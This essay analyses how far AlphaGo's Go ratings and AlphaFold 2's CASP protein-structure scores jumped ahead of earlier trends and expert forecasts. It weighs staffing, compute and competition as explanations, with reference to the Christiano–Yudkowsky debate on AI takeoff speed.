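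Under all of these variations, the jump is not trivial, but it is far smaller than the centuries that AI Impacts found for the first intercontinental missile. A reasonable summary would be 5 to 12 years, with Christiano's figure of 10 towards the upper end.

### Stones, hindsight and secrecy

Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring Go progress in handicap stones. Professional ranks are closer together than amateur ones, so a scale based on amateur handicaps might make the climb through the professional ranks look short. He also worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. His sense was that going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the earlier programs had earned their 5 dan under normal conditions. He was surprised to hear that AlphaGo Zero was eight stones better than AlphaGo,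 and said it wouldn't have shocked him if even a perfect player couldn't give Lee Sedol nine stones and win.

Christiano answered that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed number of Elo points, the number that one stone is worth among strong amateurs. He was not claiming that AlphaGo Zero could give its predecessor an eight-stone handicap. He also pointed out that the graph of one stone a year dated from 2014, before any of this happened. (Grace's report is in fact from December 2013.)

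Grace chose the measure two years before AlphaGo's first match, in a report for Yudkowsky's institute, which seems to answer the charge that it was chosen in hindsight. Even at one stone a year, the measure puts AlphaGo Zero about nine years ahead of the trend, so it doesn't make AlphaGo look predictable. Most of the difference between Christiano's two estimates came from other changes. He lowered the earlier rate from 230 points to 200, which adds about two years, and he deducted less for hardware.

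The conversion also holds up fairly well in the one case where the published results allow a test. Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that AlphaGo lost only one of about 500 games against other programs, which shows that the gap was large but not how large. Single-machine AlphaGo's four-stone handicap games against Crazy Stone allow an estimate. Four stones at 230 points each is 920, and AlphaGo's 77% score adds another 210, for a total of 1,130. The gap in DeepMind's ratings was about 990. That is close enough for this purpose, but it doesn't test the conversion at AlphaGo Zero's level.

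A series of blog posts from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, described Elo as the natural measure of playing skill. Some readers replied that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. They are right in the sense that a gain of 200 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 3.2, so a program on the old trend multiplied its odds against a fixed opponent by 3.2 every year. But measuring progress by odds instead of Elo gives the same number of years. AlphaGo Zero's 3,200 points multiply the odds by 100 million, which still takes 16 years at a factor of 3.2 a year.

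Another objection, from some readers of the debate, was that a curve's smoothness hardly matters if only DeepMind could see it. AlphaGo's strength probably rose gradually inside the company, as AlphaGo Zero's did during training, but the public saw only a few results, each far better than the last.

This is a good objection to using a laboratory's private records as proof that nothing sudden happened. It matters less for Christiano's estimate, which compares public results with a public trend and does find a jump. Outsiders also had some warning. Before AlphaGo, researchers including several who worked on AlphaGo had published a neural network that won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo's network won 85% of its games against Pachi under the same condition, an improvement of more than 600 Elo points.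 A careful observer in 2015 could have seen that neural networks worked for Go, though probably not how fast they would improve. After January 2016, it was public knowledge that DeepMind had a program of professional strength and meant to improve it.

### Reaching human level and going beyond it

Christiano first argued that beating the best human was "really just not a big discontinuity", because the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was already within one or two stones of that level. He later said he had understated how much of the gap lay in reaching Lee Sedol's level. The ratings support his correction. A program that started at Crazy Stone's 2012 level and gained 200 points a year would have caught up with the best humans in about 2021. AlphaGo did so in 2016, about five and a half years ahead of that trend.

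The other half of the lead came in the 19 months between the Lee Sedol match and the announcement of AlphaGo Zero, when DeepMind's programs gained another 1,446 points. That is about seven years of progress at the old rate. This later gain is the closer parallel to takeoff, but its ratings are also the least certain.

Impressions of how fast computers crossed the human range in Go can differ greatly because the range is so wide. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that computers took more than 30 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. The first Go program dates from 1968, and informed guesses suggest that the best programs had passed beginners by 1987. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May and AlphaGo Zero then beat that version of AlphaGo 89–11.

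Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that AI had been roughly as good as the best humans for "a week in late January". He reasoned that because DeepMind had set the date of the Lee Sedol match in advance, it would be an odd coincidence if the program were at Lee's level that day. He therefore expected one side to win by a wide margin, which is what happened. But after AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that a program might stay partly superhuman yet still beatable for longer than he had thought.

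Grace's date looks safer than a date in early 2016. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol doesn't show that the program was clearly better, because it would have won at least four of the five games 19% of the time even if the two had been equal. Master's 60–0 record is strong enough to show a clear advantage. On that evidence, computers went from beating a European champion to being clearly better than the best professionals in no more than 15 months.

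That is very short compared with the three decades before it, but partly because the professional range is narrow. Only about 600 points separate the version that beat Fan Hui from the version that beat Lee Sedol. A program improving at the old rate would have needed three years to gain those points, and AlphaGo needed five months. So even steady progress can take AI from matching ordinary experts to surpassing the best ones within a few years. People who compare AI mainly with top humans will see this as sudden, since they may have paid little attention to the decades when it was improving at amateur level.

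### What forecasters expected

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away, and they cited three sources. Two are surveys from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of "at least a decade" would have been right. The third is a 2014 *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take about ten years. Coulom knew computer Go as well as anyone, so his error shows that AlphaGo surprised at least one expert.

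Others expected it sooner. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend at the time and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year too early. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a simple form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take at most five years. Nobody systematically surveyed experts before the Fan Hui match, so the typical view is unknown.

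Bostrom's forecast is the most useful one for judging the trend because he explained its basis. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that if this continued they might beat the world champion "in about a decade". AlphaGo did so about eight years early. Because Bostrom was extrapolating from the trend, the eight years measure a departure from it and not just an error in his intuition. The ratings give a similar figure when counted from 2015, since the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol was about nine years' progress ahead of Crazy Stone after less than one year.

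Yamashita's successful forecast shows how sensitive this estimate is to its assumptions. A program would have to gain about 450 points a year to get from Crazy Stone's level to that of the best humans in four years. Yamashita must have used a much steeper trend than Bostrom, or a smaller estimate of the distance. At 450 points a year, even AlphaGo Zero would be only about two years ahead of the trend. But progress slowed after 2011, so someone who had updated Yamashita's graph in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

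On Metaculus, where members of the public estimate the chances of future events, forecasts on a Go question that covered only 2016 apparently rose from about 20% to about 90% when DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. The win was clearly a surprise, but a limited one, because a 20% chance in each coming year would mean an average wait of five years and about an even chance of seeing the event within three.

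Opinions about the Lee Sedol match were more divided. In January, one expert among those quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought it "quite likely that superhuman Go play is within reach". Lee Sedol was confident that he would win "at least this time", according to the AFP report *Game over?* (2016). On the day before the match, AlphaGo's chance of winning was 64% on the forecasting site Metaculus and 65% on Good Judgment Open. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks.

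In 2021, Yudkowsky said that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed at the time. A reader checked the two sites, found the figures of about 65%, and suggested marking the statement as false. Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to everyone, whereas he remembered what superforecasters had been saying, and he linked to a comment by one of them as an example. He added that he had bet his own money on the match and advised others to do so, and that he would be surprised if his memory were that bad.

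It is still unclear whether a group of superforecasters gave 20%. The crowd as a whole did not, and more than 80% of the forecasters on Metaculus gave a higher figure. Another reader wondered whether Yudkowsky was thinking of the earlier Metaculus question, but Yudkowsky remembered forecasts from February, after the Fan Hui result was public.

The difference between the two matches may not matter much for his argument. If the Fan Hui result surprised people and the Lee Sedol match did not, AlphaGo still surprised them. But the difference does matter for how much warning the public had. By March 2016, the average forecaster thought AlphaGo was the favourite, and someone who had given it a 65% chance of winning had little reason to change their views when it won.

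Missed forecasts show how little warning people had, but they don't measure the size of the jump. Coulom might have guessed correctly if he had known more about DeepMind's project, and the ratings would have been the same.

The forecasts were also only about whether AlphaGo would win, not by how much. In early 2017, Brundage gave a 90% chance that no human would defeat AlphaGo that year. In January 2018 he called this forecast a freebie, though he thought it had perhaps been less obvious after Lee Sedol won a game. Someone could have made all of these forecasts correctly without knowing that AlphaGo Zero would end up about 1,500 points above the best human players.

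## Protein-structure accuracy compared with earlier trends and forecasts

AlphaFold 2 got proteins' overall shapes right about two years earlier than AlQuraishi had expected in 2018, and got the details right as well about eight years earlier than he had expected. Extrapolating earlier CASP scores on the hardest proteins puts AlphaFold 2 one to five years ahead of the trend under most assumptions. The earlier trend is harder to estimate than in Go, because protein structure prediction barely improved for ten years and then began improving faster shortly before DeepMind joined.

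### Scores on the hardest targets, 1994 to 2018

CASP's targets vary greatly in difficulty, so an average over all targets can't be compared with an average over the "free-modelling" ones. Free-modelling targets have no detectable relative with a known structure to serve as a template, so they best test whether a method can work out a new shape. They are also unusually hard. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, even most CASP targets with templates are harder than a newly solved structure picked at random.

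Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess CASP14, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that free-modelling predictions were essentially random at the first CASP in 1994. After the second round, one assessor joked that failure could no longer be guaranteed. Over the next few rounds, predictions improved mainly for targets of medium difficulty, because better search tools found more distantly related proteins to use as templates. After CASP5 in 2002, progress largely stopped until CASP12 in 2016.

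AlQuraishi's account of the same period in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* is slightly different: accuracy was flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012, then rose very slightly at CASP11 and a lot at CASP12. The correlated-mutation methods from around 2010 need many related sequences, and most of CASP11's free-modelling targets had few. So part of the gain at CASP12 had probably been available for years, but it didn't show up in the scores until there were targets with enough related sequences.

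At CASP13 in 2018, scores on the hardest targets rose sharply again. CASP's organisers reported "dramatic progress" on targets without templates (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*, the assessment of the hard targets, describes a sizable improvement on top of the one from CASP11 to CASP12. For several small proteins, the best predicted backbones were within 3 ångströms of the experimental ones on average.

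According to Lupas and colleagues, the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 before CASP13 to over 60 at CASP13. These figures use the best prediction for each target, whichever group made it. The first AlphaFold made only about a third of the best predictions. Looking back after CASP14, Lupas and colleagues called its performance more incremental than transformational.

### AlQuraishi's calculation and forecasts

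AlQuraishi used a different statistic, the mean GDT_TS of the top-ranked group on free-modelling targets. automatic-ally (2018), in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a reader's notes on his post, gives approximate values from his graph. The top group's mean rose from 40 at CASP12 to about 58 at CASP13. AlQuraishi divided this gain by the average gain per round between CASP10 and CASP12:

18 / 10 = 1.8

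He described this as roughly two CASPs' worth of progress in one. The second-best group, led by Yang Zhang, made almost exactly one round's worth of progress, which would put it at about 50.

The average of 10 points combines two very different gains. AlQuraishi noted that the first AlphaFold improved on CASP12 by about as much as CASP12 had improved on CASP11, though the earlier advance attracted few headlines. If that advance was also about 18 points, the gain from CASP10 to CASP11 was only about 2, and the means for the four rounds from CASP10 were roughly 20, 22, 40 and 58. The first AlphaFold's gain was twice the recent average only because that average included the small gain from CASP10 to CASP11.

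AlQuraishi advised readers to take the calculation with a "mountainful of salt". It relied on very few rounds, and a mean can change with the difficulty of the targets.

AlQuraishi also extrapolated the trend with AlphaFold included. The mean score rose from 20 at CASP10 to 58 at CASP13, or nearly 13 points per round, so two more rounds at that rate would bring it to about 83. His own figure was about 85 by 2022, when he thought people could call the problem solved in terms of overall shape. But he saw no real reason to assume that the trend would continue without new ideas. Experimenters were not publishing new structures at an increasing rate, and DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

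His forecast for fine detail appears only in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, which he wrote after the 2020 results. He recalled thinking in 2018 that scores above 90 on most targets would take another ten years, but said he hadn't written this down at the time. His astonishment at the results may have led him to remember being more pessimistic than he was. Still, the forecast fits his 2018 post, which described high accuracy as much further off than correct overall shape.

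### The 2020 result

At CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. AlQuraishi had heard beforehand that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and he assumed this meant a median of about 80, which would have been four years of expected progress in two years. When he learned the actual median, he wrote that he had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid. He compared it to image recognition reaching its 2020 accuracy in 2012.

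Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* reports that the targets were the most difficult to date, judging by how little they resembled known structures, so easy targets don't explain the result. Few of AlphaFold 2's predictions fell far below the median, and only five of the 93 scored below 70. Two of these were for proteins whose structures had been determined by NMR, a method often used on floppy proteins. The other three were for parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold 2 wasn't designed to predict.

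By AlQuraishi's forecasts, the lead was

- **for overall shape:** 2022 − 2020 = 2 years
- **for fine detail:** 2028 − 2020 = 8 years, or 7 to 9 if "late 2020s" means 2027 to 2029.

The two-year figure understates the jump because AlphaFold 2 exceeded the level that AlQuraishi had expected for 2022. He later described that forecast as a median between 70 and 90, and AlphaFold 2 scored above that range. The eight-year figure comes closer to measuring the whole advance, but it relies on one person's memory of a rough guess.

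The scores provide a second estimate if the ones compared are the same statistic for the same kind of target. The 92.4 is a median over targets of all difficulties, while the 58 from 2018 is a mean over free-modelling targets, so the 34-point difference doesn't measure progress. A mean and a median can be far apart even on one set of targets. For example, five predictions that score 95, 94, 92, 90 and 40 have a median of 92 and a mean of 82.

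Lupas and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets. Assuming that its mean on these targets was about 85, the table gives the year in which different trends would have reached that score, based on the approximate means above.

| Rounds used for the trend | Starting point | Points per round | Year it reaches 85 | Years early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
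| CASP5 to CASP12 | 40 in 2016 | 3 | 2047 | 27 |
| CASP10 to CASP12 | 40 in 2016 | 10 | 2025 | 5 |
| CASP10 to CASP13 | 58 in 2018 | 13 | 2022 | 2 |
| CASP11 to CASP13 | 58 in 2018 | 18 | 2021 | 1 |

Only the first row passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity, and its average includes a decade of near-stagnation that ended before DeepMind took part. The second row seems to me the most reasonable measure of the combined effect of DeepMind's two systems, because it uses the field's recent rate of progress but leaves out DeepMind's own first result. The third and fourth rows measure how surprising AlphaFold 2 was once the first AlphaFold was public.

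The calculations in every row assume that scores rise linearly. Gains probably shrink as scores approach 100, so the table may understate how early AlphaFold 2 was.

### Where the second-best group stood

In the official ranking, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 90.8. These scores are sums of z-scores, which measure how far a group is above the average competitor relative to the spread between competitors. They show that AlphaFold 2 was an extreme outlier in 2020, but they can't be converted into years of progress, because a prediction's z-score depends on how well the other competitors did.

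GDT_TS is more informative. AlphaFold 2's lead on this measure depended a lot on the protein. AlQuraishi pointed to targets on which AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 and the next-best method scored 20, no better than a random shape. On easier targets, AlphaFold 2 often scored above 90 and the next-best method reached the mid-80s. For the hardest targets, Lupas and colleagues put the best predictions from other groups below 60, which means they usually had the overall shape right but not the details.

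That is close to the old trend, since a gain of 10 points per round from 40 in 2016 leads to 60 in 2020. AlQuraishi reached a similar conclusion using average error. In 2018 he had expected a median error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and in 2020 he wrote that this looked about right judging by the next-best group. The rest of the field was on course to match his forecast, which failed because of one competitor.

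*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes that AlphaFold 2's lead came on top of major improvements by other groups, and on targets with templates, the second-best method of 2020 outperformed the best of 2018. DeepMind's lead on free-modelling targets still grew, from about 8 points in 2018, or less than two years of progress at the old rate, to at least 20 or 25 points in 2020, or four to five years of progress.

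### Had CASP13 already revealed a steeper trend?

One could argue that AlphaFold 2 merely continued a trend that began at CASP12. The approximate mean scores from the previous three rounds, 22, 40 and 58, lie on a straight line that would reach 76 in the next round. AlphaFold 2's score of about 85 is only half a round ahead of that line. On this view, anyone who had extended the line would have expected most of the gain.

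But the line contains only two gains, too few to show how much the size of a gain varies. If harder targets at CASP13 had lowered AlphaFold's mean by five points, to 53, the latest gain would have been 13 points, and projecting it forward would have given a forecast of 66 for CASP14 instead of 76. AI Impacts accepts a faster trend only at its third data point, and it's debatable whether this one had three by 2018, since the first would be CASP11, which hardly improved on the flat years.

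The two gains also had different causes. The CASP12 gain came from using correlated mutations, with help from deep learning. AlQuraishi thought that CASP13 looked like two rounds of progress in one because two academic groups had each made a separate improvement. Xu's group predicted distances between amino acids but had a simple program for building the structure, while Zhang's had a sophisticated building program but predicted only contacts. The groups worked in secret between rounds, so he guessed that the field might not have combined the two improvements until CASP14. AlphaFold in effect got the benefit of both at once. If he's right, the first AlphaFold brought forward some of the progress due in 2020, and one might have expected a smaller gain in CASP14.

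The steeper line also describes only DeepMind's scores. Other groups' scores rose from about 50 in 2018 to below 60 in 2020, which is no faster than before. DeepMind had taken part only once before CASP14, so its record was a single data point, and AlphaFold 2 was a new design rather than a refinement of the system that produced that point. A forecaster could still have guessed, with good reason, that a company with DeepMind's record in Go was likely to do something impressive again, but that would have been a judgement about the company rather than an extrapolation of the scores.

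### How the measure changes the size of the jump

GDT_TS gives partial credit for being within 8 ångströms of the right position, which is a large error if the purpose is to design a drug. GDT_HA, the high-accuracy version, halves all the distances, so it averages the percentages of amino acids within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Take a prediction with a GDT_TS of 72 that gets 15% of positions within 0.5 ångströms, 40% within 1, 65% within 2 and 85% within 4. On the stricter measure it scores only 51:

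GDT_HA = (15 + 40 + 65 + 85) / 4 = 51

On the stricter measure, GDT_HA, the problem looked much further from solved in 2018. By automatic-ally's reading, the first AlphaFold raised the top group's mean score from 27 to 40, again about twice the usual gain, so the usual gain was about 6.5 points per round. At that rate, going from 40 to 85 would have taken about 14 years, compared with a little over five years to go from 58 to 85 on GDT_TS.

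GDT_HA differs from GDT_TS only in replacing the percentage within 8 ångströms with the percentage within 0.5, so it can be at most 25 points lower. If AlphaFold 2's mean GDT_TS on the hardest targets was 85, its mean GDT_HA was at least 60. That is at least 20 points higher than the first AlphaFold's, or about six years of ordinary progress in two. If its mean GDT_HA was 70, the gain was about nine years of progress in two. Measured by GDT_TS, the gain was between five and six years. AlphaFold 2 was therefore at least four years early relative to its predecessor by GDT_HA, and possibly seven, compared with about three and a half by GDT_TS.

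Biologists more often use the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom's predicted and true positions. AlQuraishi reported that AlphaFold 2's median RMSD for the backbone was below 1.6 ångströms, a level he hadn't expected until the end of the decade. This lead of about ten years was the largest in any of his comparisons. In 2018, he might even have said that such accuracy would require detailed simulations of the physics.

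The Oxford group's post gives figures that look much worse. It puts only 36% of AlphaFold 2's predictions below 2 ångströms and the mean at 3.8. Part of the reason is probably that RMSD is very sensitive to a few badly placed atoms. In a chain of 100 amino acids, suppose that 95 are off by just under 1 ångström and a loose end of five is off by 15. The GDT_TS is 95, but the RMSD is

√((95 × 1² + 5 × 15²) / 100) ≈ 3.5 ångströms

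AlQuraishi's forecast of 4 for 2022 was for the median, which a few bad predictions affect much less than the mean. Comparing that forecast with AlphaFold 2's mean of 3.8 would misleadingly suggest that AlphaFold 2 was just two years early.

None of these measures directly shows whether a prediction is useful. AlQuraishi warned in 2018 that a good average over the whole protein can hide errors in the part that carries out its function. Lupas and colleagues tested usefulness on a protein from their own laboratory. They had X-ray data for it but had failed for almost ten years to solve its structure, because they needed a fairly accurate starting model. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored around 80 and let them solve the structure readily. The next-best predictions, at around 55, had the right overall shape but too many local errors to make good starting models. That gap equals about five years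 of progress at the old rate of 10 points per round, and it determined whether this laboratory could solve the structure.

### CASP15 to CASP17

Accuracy for single proteins then plateaued. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) compares the best prediction from any group for each target across three rounds of CASP. At CASP14, the median score was above 90 and the mean was slightly below 90. Scores rose a little at CASP15 in 2022 and hardly at all at CASP16 in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out by then. Most of the remaining improvement came from the worst predictions becoming rarer.

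The organisers think that most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. The plateau is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about the pace of AI, because scores are near their ceiling and even a much better method would score almost the same as AlphaFold 2. There is still some room for improvement, mainly on large proteins. At CASP16, even the best prediction scored below 90 for 21 targets or parts of targets, and all but three of these came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids.

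In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also call the progress since CASP15 subtle. They found that for every target, at least one group predicted the correct overall fold. The leading groups mostly used AlphaFold 2 or 3 and improved the results by finding more related sequences, choosing which part of the protein to model, or generating many candidates. Groups still commonly struggled to pick the best candidate.

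Predictions for complexes of several proteins also improved suddenly. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that at least one group made a successful prediction for 31% of complexes at CASP14 and for 90% at CASP15. A successful prediction scored above 0.5 on each of four measures, so the percentages don't show how much accuracy rose. The main cause was AlphaFold-Multimer, which DeepMind trained on complexes using a design similar to AlphaFold 2's. The improvement is therefore better counted as an extension of the same advance to a second problem than as an independent jump.

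Progress on complexes then slowed too. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a smaller gain at CASP16, some of which may reflect easier targets. The best predictions scored an average of about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between proteins, probably still short of experimental accuracy. By 2024, there had been no comparable jump for RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Deep learning did no better than older methods, and almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available. The organisers suspect the main reason is that there are far fewer known RNA structures to learn from.

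A ceiling on scores can't explain slow progress where predictions are still inaccurate. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral attributes the slow progress to reliance on correlated mutations, which were central to AlphaFold 2's success. This explanation fits antibodies well, since they and their targets lack such mutations, but it fits single proteins less well because their scores had little room left to rise.

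For CASP17 in 2026, the organisers chose targets on which deep learning had struggled. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) lists, among others, antibodies bound to their antigens, RNA, proteins with few known relatives and very large proteins. Average scores could therefore fall even if the methods improved.

The CASP17 results came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results, as the leading groups did at CASP16. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether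 CASP17 ended the plateau.

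## Compute, staffing and competition as explanations

Christiano thinks DeepMind could get years ahead in Go mainly because so few people had worked on it. The two best programs before AlphaGo were Zen, written mostly by one programmer, and Crazy Stone, written by a single researcher, Rémi Coulom. Christiano said in 2021 that a jump of a few years is about what one should expect when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individuals. In a crowded field, many well-funded groups competing to improve the same measure have usually found the easy gains already, so a newcomer can't collect them all at once.

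If five people are working on a problem and a laboratory assigns 50 people to it for two years, the laboratory contributes 100 person-years, as much as the five would in 20 years. This would produce at most 20 years' worth of the field's progress, because 50 people working at once get less done per person than five who can build on each other's results for two decades. In an industry of 10,000 researchers, 100 person-years is less than four days' work.

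The real numbers are roughly compatible with this. DeepMind's AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and its AlphaGo Zero paper has 17. If the equivalent of 15 people worked full time for three years, they did 45 person-years of work, which would take a team of two more than 20 years. Staffing could therefore account for a lead of 5 to 12 years even if each person at DeepMind was only half as productive.

AlphaZero is close to a controlled test, since the same laboratory applied the same algorithm to three games. Its lead was far smaller in chess, where developers had competed for decades, than in shogi or Go. Frequent draws and the type of network explain some of the difference. But chess gains were also modest when other people added neural networks. Stockfish became roughly 100 points stronger when its developers added one in 2020.

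### What the argument implies for AI research

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected these sums to grow into the trillions before AI transformed the world, and thought that hundreds of billions would already make it hard for anyone to get far ahead. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly on data centres. If Christiano is right, rivals would already have made most of the improvements available to a project attempting a leap like AlphaGo's in general AI.

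The argument depends on how new spending compares with everything spent before, so very fast growth in spending weakens it. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if cumulative spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. A company could then spend more than the whole field had spent before it, as DeepMind probably did in Go.

He also conceded that if AI improving AI resembled AlphaZero, it would happen extremely fast. He expects something more gradual because he thinks AI will take over AI research when it is about as fast as people at doing it. If it were already much faster, it would have taken over earlier. In his example, AI's output doubles in a year while people do most of the research, then in six months and then in three once AI does most of it. He allowed for a sudden jump if companies were unable or unwilling to use AI for AI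 research and then suddenly started. Automated AI research would then be a neglected field with a lot of money about to enter it, much like Go in 2014. This now looks less likely, because the leading companies openly pursue automated research.

Yudkowsky objected that companies can hold large leads even where rivals invest billions, and gave the chipmakers TSMC and Nvidia as examples. Christiano replied that Nvidia could sell its chips for about ten times what they cost to make only because the market had been small, and predicted that competition would erode the markup. But Nvidia's gross margins were still above 70% in 2025, after several years of very high demand. This failed prediction counts against Christiano's view that competition closes gaps. It counts less against his claim about jumps, since Nvidia kept its lead through regular improvements rather than one leap.

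### Training compute in Go

DeepMind needed thousands of TPUs to train AlphaGo Zero, though four were enough to run the finished program. In his 2017 post, Yudkowsky cited the four TPUs as one of the program's striking features, along with the fact that it became superhuman after three days of self-play.

Silver and colleagues give about 0.4 seconds for each search of 1,600 simulations. At 150 moves per game, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run needed

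4,900,000 × 150 × 0.4 ≈ 294 million seconds

of machine time. Three days contain 259,200 seconds, so about 1,100 machines must have been playing at once. If each had four TPUs, like the machine that played the matches, that makes about 4,500 chips. DeepMind reported using 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games later that year, so the estimate is plausible.

The 40-day run was much larger. Judging by the layer sizes that DeepMind published, the bigger network needs about 34 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one position. The 29 million games therefore required roughly

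29 million × 150 moves × 1,600 simulations × 34 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training compute grew 300,000-fold between those two systems. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, which implies 1.5 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, its largest language model in 2020. DeepMind had used about half as much three years earlier to train a system for a board game.

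This was far more than the trend in AI would have suggested. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) looks at systems that set records for training compute. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, the record doubled about once a year between 2015 and 2022. Without them, it doubled around every six months, about as quickly as it had from 2010 to 2015. Including them makes growth look slower because they used so much compute, so early, that later records were not far above them. One of the study's authors has said that he leans towards treating both programs as off-trend. The study also warns that records mostly reflect a few compute-intensive attempts to advance the state of the art, and DeepMind's work on Go fits that description.

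DeepMind increased staff and computing power at the same time as it changed the method, so Go is poor evidence that performance can jump while resources grow steadily.

### Scaling experiments in Hex

If strength depends predictably on compute, someone who knew DeepMind's budget could have anticipated much of the jump. Jones (2021) tested whether it does in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, so researchers can make the problem harder in small steps.

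Jones used a version of AlphaZero to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games to rate them. He also matched the best snapshots against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, to find where perfect play fell on the rating scale.

The best rating a network could reach with a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern on every board. With too little compute, a network played no better than at random. Past a threshold, its rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play. Each one-step increase in board size required four times as much compute to improve on random play and seven times as much to reach perfect play. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore required about 49 times as much compute as on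 a 7×7 board. Curves that Jones fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the predictions became more accurate as he included more board sizes in the fit.

On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Christiano pointed out a simple model that gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2n numbers and the other draws n, each of the 3n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 2n/3n = 2/3. Training might then amount to trying strategies and keeping the best, though Jones says the agreement between the two figures may be a coincidence.

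Jones didn't know beforehand whether he would see spikes, which might have meant that a network had discovered some key insight, and he found none. He warned that this could be specific to Hex, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results by Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago. All three games are much simpler than Go, so the same slope may not apply to Go.

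Playing strength can rise smoothly with compute and still jump suddenly over time. In Hex on a 9×9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 points apart. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 points, so covering that distance takes 10,000 times as much compute. If the compute available to Hex programmers doubled every year, they would need about 13 years. A company that entered the field with 10,000 times as much compute could do it in its first project.

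If the Hex slope held in Go, a rival with DeepMind's algorithm and a hundredth of its training compute would be 1,000 points weaker, or five years behind at the old rate of progress. Training compute could therefore account for about half of DeepMind's lead. But this calculation assumes that the rival has the algorithm, which mattered partly because it let DeepMind use thousands of chips effectively. Pre-AlphaGo programs hardly trained at all and got diminishing returns from extra compute during play, so they couldn't have used DeepMind's compute nearly as well.

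Jones also measured how far training can replace search during play. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a Hex program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This makes it less surprising that AlphaGo Zero could play on four chips, because more training can reduce the compute a program needs during play.

### Was protein structure prediction crowded?

AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for Christiano. Academic groups had competed at CASP since 1994, and dozens of them entered each round. Nor did DeepMind win by using an enormous amount of compute. Jumper and colleagues trained the network on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days. Even if every core had worked at its full speed of about 60 trillion operations per second, the total would be

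128 × 60 trillion × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations,

about a thirtieth of AlphaGo Zero's. At Google's list price of around $8 an hour for eight cores, this run would have cost an outside customer about $34,000. The whole project cost far more, because DeepMind also trained preliminary networks and tried many designs that didn't work. But a university group that knew the final design could have afforded to train it.

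Staffing and skill are better explanations. AlphaFold 2's paper lists 19 people as equal contributors, including specialists in machine learning, software engineering and structural biology. A typical academic competitor was a professor with a few students, each of whom needed results to publish. Students in such a group would probably have published AlphaFold 2's ideas in separate papers, and nobody would have had the job of combining them into one system.

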